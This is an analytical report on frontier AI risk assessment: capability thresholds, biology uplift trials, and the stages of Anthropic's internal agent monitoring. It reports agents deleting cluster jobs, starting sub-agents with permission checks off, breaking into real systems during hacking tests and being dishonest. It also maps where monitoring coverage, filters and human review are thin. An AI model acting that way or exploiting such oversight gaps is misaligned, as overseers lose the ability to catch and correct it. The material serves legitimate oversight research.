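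The outcome of Anthropic's follow-up was a reason to contact the other 11 respondents as well. If up to five of the 16 misunderstood the question or changed their minds when they thought about it, some of the others may have done so too. Someone might have pictured a more senior researcher, or assumed that the tools would stay as they were. Mistakes in this direction may well have been rarer, because the threshold was already high and most of the confusion seems to have involved easier thresholds. Still, checking would have taken only 11 more conversations. If that was too many, Anthropic could have looked for contradictions within those respondents' answers, such as calling replacement unlikely but reporting an enormous gain in productivity. Estimates of that gain ranged from 30% to 700% across the survey.

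METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It had more serious objections to the survey itself, where the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A company that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act at a probability of 1%, and this survey could not distinguish 1% from 49%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

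Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help Anthropic decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have nudged people toward a negative answer. The question also specified "modest" improvements in scaffolding and tools, but the risk report left out the word "modest". The omission matters because, according to the system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

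The survey's sample of 16 was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all sincerely answered no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR also doubts, based on its randomized trials with software developers, that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, and a larger survey would not fix that problem.

None of this shows that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the original risk report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had largely automated any dangerous field of research. Based on that risk report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

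Failing to notice that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would also have made little difference. The threshold required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to the model, and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* made that case anyway. Anthropic had earlier been similarly cautious about its biological threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to argue over whether five employees misread a question, but this only works while the safeguards are easy enough to adopt before the developer is sure they are necessary.

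### Evidence after the tests ran out

Anthropic has since relied more on its experience of using the models. In April 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model", according to a system card passage quoted in a discussion that andsoitis started. Daily use covers far more kinds of work than a benchmark does, but outsiders can't check this evidence, and the people judging the model are employees of the company that wants to release it.

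By August, Anthropic no longer used junior staff as its test. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company now considers whether a model could substitute for its entire research staff and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Doubled progress is its threshold for stronger safeguards, and it regards that threshold as an early warning. By August, a substantial number of engineers also thought that AI might fully replace them within months.

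Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score and may exaggerate the unreleased model's lead over it. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a model could score 85% without being able to replace the staff, which would be a false alarm. Grading errors could also lower a score this high. With the error rates in the earlier example, a model with a true score of 85% would get just under 84%, and Anthropic would miss it.

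To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic combines many test results into an index and compares new models with the earlier trend. Its Opus models were on the trend line in August, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic did not think AI assistance had caused the jump. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and lowered its confidence in that conclusion because its most concrete tests were saturating.

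The amount of code that staff produce does not saturate, but it is also hard to score accurately. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at the company, a conclusion that others at METR dispute. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work done. Even if each researcher's output did double, the pace of progress would not necessarily double, because experiments also need computing power.

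## A threshold treated as crossed under doubt: biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A developer can grade its tests perfectly and still not know whether a model has crossed a threshold, if the tests measure something easier than the dangerous task itself. Anthropic had this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic announced the decision in *Activating ASL3 protections* and left open the possibility of removing or adjusting the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

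The safeguards have two parts. AI classifiers check requests and replies in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, against theft. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold or that the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

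### The threshold and the tests

The threshold covers significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but Anthropic worded it in two ways. In the system card, the model has to help people create or obtain such a weapon "and deploy" it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in a footnote, so help with one stage might be enough. Opus 4 was much better at some stages than at others, so whether it crossed the threshold could depend on the choice between "and" and "or".

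Anthropic compared Opus 4 with a line it had drawn for each of several tests.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without the model is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| The model works through two long virology tasks alone | Below 50% rules out a crossing; above 80% indicates one | 83% and 72% |
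| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The planning trial came closest to what the threshold describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write their plans. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made critical mistakes, and the ratio between the two scores was below the limit for acceptable risk. However, Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

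That was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic reported plus or minus 13 points for both averages. If that figure is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9.

The trial probably could not have confirmed a crossing either. Anthropic's line for a significant added risk was a ratio of 5 or a raw gain of 0.8. The internet group scored 25%, so even a model that wrote flawless plans for everyone would have produced a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 0.75. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave it in doubt, but probably not show that it had crossed the line.

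The other tests gave mixed results. The 83% on the first virology task was only just above the threshold, and it was the highest of five attempts, which tends to overstate a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic tested at the same time, scored 55% and 64% on the two tasks. Those scores also fell in the range that called for more evaluation, but Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need the new safeguards. The image questions were no longer informative because an earlier Claude model had already beaten the experts. On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable.

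Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Their reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they are hard to compare with a threshold.

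### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether Opus 4 had actually crossed the threshold comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran that summer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Opus 4 was available from the first day. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial came close to measuring the help that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to prevent.

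Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) managed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

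Most of the secondary results favored the AI group, which had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

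The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most plausible reading is that AI provides a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, and reaching a later step is not the same as producing a virus.

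### What the trial could not rule out

An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard two-sided test would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

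The laboratory result still narrowly clears the models, because its upper limit of 2.62 is below the 2.8 threshold in Anthropic's planning trial. As a precaution, Anthropic kept that threshold similar to the one it would use for real-world help. But the conclusion is weak, because one more successful student in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 3.1, above the threshold.

The trial's result is also hard to apply to the threshold. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They chose freely among the models, so the result is not specific to Opus 4. They were ordinary volunteers with a four-hour introduction to AI, while the threshold is meant to cover highly motivated people who may have much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

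Opus 4 probably gave novices some help in the laboratory, but probably less than most people would call significant. If so, the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic's safeguards were a precaution against a danger it did not yet pose. The chance that this is wrong is still large enough to justify the precaution for a developer that greatly fears failing to catch a dangerous model.

### The same kind of model, at a desk

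A trial of computer-based tasks produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is almost the same as the high end of the laboratory trial's. The two results do not contradict each other, because this ratio compares accuracy and the laboratory trial's compares completed work.

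Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with 57 participants, 47 of whom typically completed one task each, and a few participants found some of the questions online. But these flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

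AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, even before any lab work begins. Novices may not know what to ask, and they cannot easily tell a good answer from a wrong one stated confidently. Benchmark questions avoid this difficulty because experts write them in technical language that already supplies much of the reasoning.

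Laboratory work then adds problems that a written answer does not solve. Participants in Active Site's trial got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were right no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Better training might have helped, but people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

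Help with one part of a long process also raises the overall success rate by fewer percentage points. Suppose three tasks have independent success rates of 55%, 30% and 40% without AI. Then 6.6% of people complete all three. If AI raises the first rate to 69% and changes nothing else, 8.3% complete them. A benchmark on the first task would show a clear improvement, but a trial of the whole sequence would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect the increase from 6.6% to 8.3%.

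Experts seem to underestimate these obstacles. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval, so the trial does not show that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps.

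Neither trial used a 2026 model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model's answers about these weapons as often highly accurate and practical, but not new, complete or detailed enough at critical stages to make attackers with low to medium resources more capable. The company had called the previous model's answers "occasionally actionable". If newer models really are giving more practical answers, the laboratory result for mid-2025 models will become less reassuring with each release.

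### Google DeepMind's two steps

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level, the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. If a model has not reached the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level, so the gap has to be at least as large as the progress expected between rounds.

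After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also allows the company to move the alert threshold if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This prevents a badly placed alert from going off for every later model, but it shortens the warning time.

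This design can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose one model in ten has reached the critical level, and the alert catches 95% of those but also goes off for 30% of the rest. About a quarter of alerts will be correct. If a fuller assessment then confirms 90% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones, about three quarters of its confirmations will be correct. However, the two steps together catch only about 86% of the dangerous models, compared with 95% for the alert alone. The combined figures also depend on errors in the two steps being independent, which is doubtful when the same experts work on both.

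Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the closest parallel to Opus 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. The alert rested mainly on the model's general ability and on the judgment of 15 experts, who estimated how much its help would raise an attack's chance of success. Forecasters in Active Site's trial found this kind of judgment very difficult. The company released the model with extra safeguards.

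Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that by November, further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better on a set of laboratory-research questions. In the meantime, the company had rewritten the critical level. Under the old definition, a model reached it by being able to significantly assist an attacker with few resources. Under the new one, the model's help must add to the harm expected in particular scenarios. The new definition is closer to what matters, but because of the change, the fact that Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold is not evidence that it is less capable.

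For hacking, Google DeepMind described the follow-up tests in more detail. Gemini 3 Pro set off the alert by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the previous generation. Each challenge isolates one difficult part of an attack, such as exploiting a known flaw. The model used unintended shortcuts in two of the challenges. Experts read the transcripts, concluded that it could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as passes.

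The follow-up used 13 more realistic challenges, in which the model had to carry out a whole attack, from scouting the target through several break-ins. It completed none, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level. With only 13 challenges, the model's true success rate on such attacks could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence, if the challenges are a random sample. The critical level also covers help for human attackers, and a skilled hacker may gain a lot from a model that gets stuck halfway. The company's conclusion is plausible, but the new tests show only that the model failed to carry out a whole attack alone.

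The follow-up mainly changed the official verdict, and Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place for both hacking and biology. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. A mistaken verdict would matter most if the company used it to remove the safeguards.

### Insurance and its price

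Anthropic had practical reasons for acting early. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model clearly needed them, and it expected to have to correct them in use. Tests also take longer as a model gets closer to the threshold. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay drawing on Active Site's trial, likewise recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them. It also notes that rigorous trials do not fit commercial release schedules. A company that waited for such evidence would add safeguards only after it had replaced the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, and the trial's results came out in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6.

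This argument is strong as long as the safeguards impose little burden. It does not depend on Opus 4 having crossed the threshold, and it would apply equally to a somewhat weaker model. That is also its weakness, because it gives no way to decide how weak a model must be to go without the safeguards.

Other critics doubt that the published evidence supports any verdict, a question Ho and Berg (2025) raised within weeks of the release in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic's planning trial had about nine people per group, and the company kept some thresholds and results secret because they were sensitive. Its competitors had published even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. The secrecy is defensible, but it leaves outsiders unable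 to tell whether Anthropic weighed the evidence carefully or reached the conclusion that suited it.

Some would discount Active Site's result as well. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are probably the wrong people to study, because help for experts matters more and comes first. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro similarly found that it might save trained users time, but that it gave less trained people little help and sometimes made things worse. This is a good reason to run trials with experts, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic's alarm was false, because the ASL-3 threshold is about people with basic training.

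Very few people who ask about virology are planning an attack, so even an accurate classifier will mostly block students and scientists with legitimate questions. Anthropic called false positives inevitable and said it had reduced them significantly before release. It also offers exemptions to vetted organizations that it already has a relationship with, which helps established laboratories more than students or new companies. After its own alert, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions safely. That measure covers every subject, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the biological safeguards.

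The effect on later warnings is harder to measure, and no evidence from these cases shows that people have stopped heeding them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes the company over a promise. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It then treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without a public definition of ASL-4 in its policy, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. A provisional finding makes such disputes more likely, because the company can apply a level's safeguards without conceding that its model has reached that level. Google DeepMind's later report on Deep Think was brief, but it did explain publicly how the doubt had been resolved.

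## Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents: many flags, about fifty reviews a week

A company can spend months deciding whether one model has crossed a biological threshold, but it can't spend that long on every alarm from its AI agent monitors. By September 2026, Anthropic's monitors were flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week from the company's internal agents, and its staff were reading about 50. Software chooses most of the transcripts they read, so a monitor can correctly flag a dangerous action without anyone ever seeing the flag.

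Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes the monitoring as "offline", meaning that monitors read the record after the agent has acted. This can't prevent harm, but staff may still be able to undo the damage and correct the model. A separate set of monitors can block an action before it happens.

### From one step to a human reader

Suppose an engineer asks Mythos Preview to repair some data-processing software, and the agent works through 100 steps. At each step it receives a prompt, reasons, and replies, often with a command to run. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, may look at this work.

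The reply-only monitor reads the model's reasoning and its reply. It covers every step with written reasoning in the most common agent software, and 5% of such steps elsewhere if they show signs of tool use. The full monitor also reads the prompt, so it can compare what the agent did with what the engineer wanted. It covers a random 25% of the steps in which an agent takes an action through the most common software, plus everything the reply-only monitor flags. The more actions a run contains, the more likely this random sampling is to include at least one of them. For ten actions, the chance is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

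Flags from both monitors go to a second stage, where filters discard common kinds of false positive. These filters remove 95% of the full monitor's flags. A tool then summarizes the remaining transcripts and brings about 30 summaries a week to a researcher's attention. Across the whole pipeline, specialists in AI control read about 50 trajectories, or records of runs, each week. When one worries them, they report it on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Staff are less likely to pursue a rare failure that has no clear path to a major incident.

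### What the flag rates measure

Anthropic tested two versions of the full monitor on transcripts with known problems and reported how much ordinary internal traffic each one flagged. The early version gave its verdict immediately, while the later one reasons before giving one.

| What the monitor read | Early version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that staff made for an internal attack exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
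| Real transcripts with reckless or insecure behavior | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behavior | 92% | 100% |
| 69 test runs in which the model achieved a side objective | 70% | 93% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The reply-only monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. It caught 72% of synthetic replies with harmful reasoning when it checked them one at a time. In another test, it caught 96% of conversations, with several chances to flag each one.

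The later version of the full monitor catches more in most of these tests, but it also flags more than three times as much ordinary traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the side-objective runs imply that a flag from the early version multiplied the odds of bad behavior by about 230 (0.70/0.003), while a flag from the later version multiplied them by about 93 (0.93/0.01). Each flag is therefore weaker evidence of bad behavior than before, though some of the extra flags may reflect changes in what staff were asking the model to do rather than changes in the monitor.

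Anthropic labels the figure for internal traffic "lower is better", which treats these flags as false alarms. With π, r and f again standing for the base rate, recall and the false-positive rate, the share of traffic that a monitor flags is

flag rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of traffic. If one case in 100,000 is bad, correct flags make up at most 0.001% of traffic, so the false-positive rate is almost exactly 1%. If 0.5% of cases are bad and the monitor catches 90% of them, correct flags make up 0.45% of traffic, the false-positive rate is about 0.55%, and nearly half the flags are correct.

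Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what counts as bad. Deliberate sabotage is presumably very rare, but the instructions Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also tell the monitors to look for severe violations of a user's intent and deception of the user. Those are probably much more common, and the pipeline found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had noticed. A flag on one of these instances would be correct, though it would count as a false positive if the monitors were judged only on sabotage.

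Reading 50 trajectories a week doesn't establish the precision of the flags either, because the second stage picks the ones that look worst, and those are weak evidence about the thousands it doesn't pick. Staff could instead set aside ten of the 50 weekly reviews for flags chosen at random. After a year they would have read 520 of these, and if none showed bad behavior, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of flags were correct. That would rule out the scenario in which half of the flags are correct, but it would still allow for nearly 600 correct flags out of 100,000 a week.

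### Figures that may not fit together

The figure of 100,000 comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published five months after the April update. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, quote it in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, along with a rate of one to two flagged transcripts per thousand. They infer that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If staff read 50 of those, they read at most one in a million, the most severe case of the audit-budget limit.

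The April and September figures may describe different stages of monitoring, so combining them could easily give a wrong result. Combined, they imply that the monitors flag 100,000 transcripts, the filter removes 95%, and people read 1% of the remaining 5,000. But in April the full monitor flagged 1% of the traffic it read, five to ten times the September rate. The monitors may have improved, or the September figure may count flags that had already passed a filter. If that filter also removed 95%, the monitors had originally raised about 2 million flags.

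The April and September figures may also use different units. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If they produced most of the 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts, each agent finished one every three to six minutes. But in April, Anthropic said most of its transcripts contained many actions, and people often gave Mythos Preview tasks lasting hours or days. So a "transcript" in the September count is probably smaller than a whole task. In April the monitors were also reading individual steps, so 1% of traffic doesn't mean 1% of transcripts.

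Finally, the estimate that people read one flag in 2,000 is rough, because the 50 reviews come from the risk reports and cover the whole pipeline, while the 100,000 flags cover only one platform. None of these doubts is large enough to change the conclusion that people read almost none of the flags.

### What the filter loses

To test the full monitor's second stage, Anthropic mixed the five transcripts from the attack exercise into a day of traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the 95% interval for this stage's recall runs from 28% to more than 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from the reply-only monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without checking how the changes affect recall.

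Losing a fifth of the correct flags might still be worthwhile. Suppose the monitors raise 100,000 flags in a week and 50 are correct. A filter that keeps 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the total leaves 40 correct flags among 5,000, which raises precision from 0.05% to 0.8%. But staff can still read only 50. If the summarizing tool picked those 50 at random, staff would find 0.4 correct flags on average. If it ranked the flags perfectly, they would find all 40. In this example, how the tool selects the 50 matters far more than the filter, and Anthropic has tested that step least. Pistillo and colleagues quote the August risk report as acknowledging that the company had not extensively evaluated the summarizing or the human review.

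The April update also describes two occasions on which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs (programs that were running or waiting to run) on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage focuses on the paths to catastrophe that worry the company most, which don't include accidental deletions. Dropping the flags was correct by that standard, but Anthropic also wants the pipeline to surface clear violations of what a user intended, so the second stage should have passed both on.

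By August the trade-off had become steeper. In Mowshowitz's reading of that month's report, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives in two of the tests. If it kept 40% of them, it would multiply the odds that a surviving flag was correct by 74 (0.4 × 185), compared with about 16 for the filter in the example above. A much larger share of the flags reaching reviewers would then be correct, but 60% of the real cases would be missing.

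Mowshowitz would tolerate losing some real cases if the losses were random, because enough others would still get through, but worries that the losses follow a predictable pattern. The job deletions seem to fit such a pattern, since a filter that discards one accident because accidents are not a priority will probably discard the next.

### Work that the monitors do not read

Some transcripts never reach a monitor. Outside the most common agent software, the full monitor reads only 0.2% of internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of traffic in general. At the 0.2% rate, a run with ten tool-using steps has about a 2% chance of having any of them sampled. These shares were unchanged in the August report, but the full monitor had moved to the newer Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, states that about half of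 all text from the common agent software passes through the full monitor at some point.

The same commentary describes another job deletion, which no monitor could have flagged. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

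Anthropic compares gaps in coverage to a fixed reduction in recall. On that view, the recall of the whole system is a product:

overall recall = share monitored × first-stage recall × second-stage recall × reviewers' recall

If the monitors cover half of the relevant work and catch 90% of the bad cases there, the second stage keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 90% of what they see, the whole system catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%, of bad cases. A company with such a system could still truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of planted attacks. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing whether Anthropic's monitoring could be evaded and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

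Anthropic is less worried about low recall mainly because a model with harmful aims would probably act on them more than once. With an overall recall of 32%, the chance of catching at least one of five independent attempts is about 86%. To show that repeated attempts are likely, Anthropic imagines a model that decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack. The chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, whatever its attack rate, so it is more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

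This is correct, but it depends heavily on the word "never". At that rate, the model has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. If it attacks at all, the chance that it does so only once is 58%. That chance falls as the model attacks more often, so the argument is reassuring mainly about a frequent attacker. The argument also assumes that misses are independent, and the two deletions that the second stage dropped suggest that they may not be.

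After learning in July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it had automatically reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Wider coverage raises the first factor in the product, but it also produces more flags. Unless Anthropic adds reviewers, the second stage will have to discard a larger share of them.

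### A sudden surge

Pistillo and colleagues consider a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, staff would need 100 weeks to review them all, even if they reviewed nothing else. If ordinary flags already took up 45 of the 50 weekly reviews, staff would need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to clear the backlog.

A real surge would probably not happen this way. Five thousand flags from one incident are likely to have a common cause, which someone could find by reading a few of them, and staff would surely work faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident. The more likely harm is that reviewers would miss unrelated cases. Anthropic's second stage selects the cases that look most concerning and has room for about 30 summaries a week. If flags from one incident took all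 those places, an unrelated case that would normally have ranked tenth might rank five-hundredth, and nobody would read it. This could happen even if every flag in the surge were a false positive.

Delay also matters, because agents keep working before anyone reviews a flag. Anthropic reported in August that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. OpenAI has described a faster case, in which its monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later. Two and a half hours still went by before anyone stopped the run.

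### Measuring performance through to the reader

Outside researchers have criticized both Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing results for their monitors but not for the later stages of review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. The April test is a partial exception, but with only five transcripts it does little to answer the criticism. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags everything employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

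GovAI wants companies to report what share of their models' output they monitor in each type of use, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It says the attacks must resemble what a misaligned model might do. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting those that get past both monitors and people. They cite US airports, where the authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether screeners spot them. They would also measure the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix.

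These tests would take little of the reviewers' time. If a company planted 60 transcripts and all of them reached reviewers, it could be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar ones would too. Planting 60 per quarter would use fewer than five of the 50 weekly reviews. The results would probably overstate the monitoring's performance somewhat because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

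Neither proposal includes the share of flags that are correct, which is an odd omission. A company could improve its score on planted attacks by loosening its filters so that more cases of every kind reach reviewers. The reviewers would then have less time for each case, and delays would grow. Reading a random sample of flags at each stage would show how many false positives came with the extra recall.

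Reviewers' verdicts also need checking. In a related system, Anthropic's monitors flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. Anthropic found that people had in some cases dismissed these flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If reviewers wrongly dismiss correct flags, a precision figure based on their decisions will be too low, and staff who trust it may make the filters stricter and discard even more correct flags.

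### A search through 133 million exchanges

When a search raises few enough flags, people can read all the ones they consider relevant. Anthropic came close to this in 2026, after discovering that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. In that time, about 50,000 contractors vetted by outside vendors produced around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so Anthropic had to go back to the transcripts it had kept.

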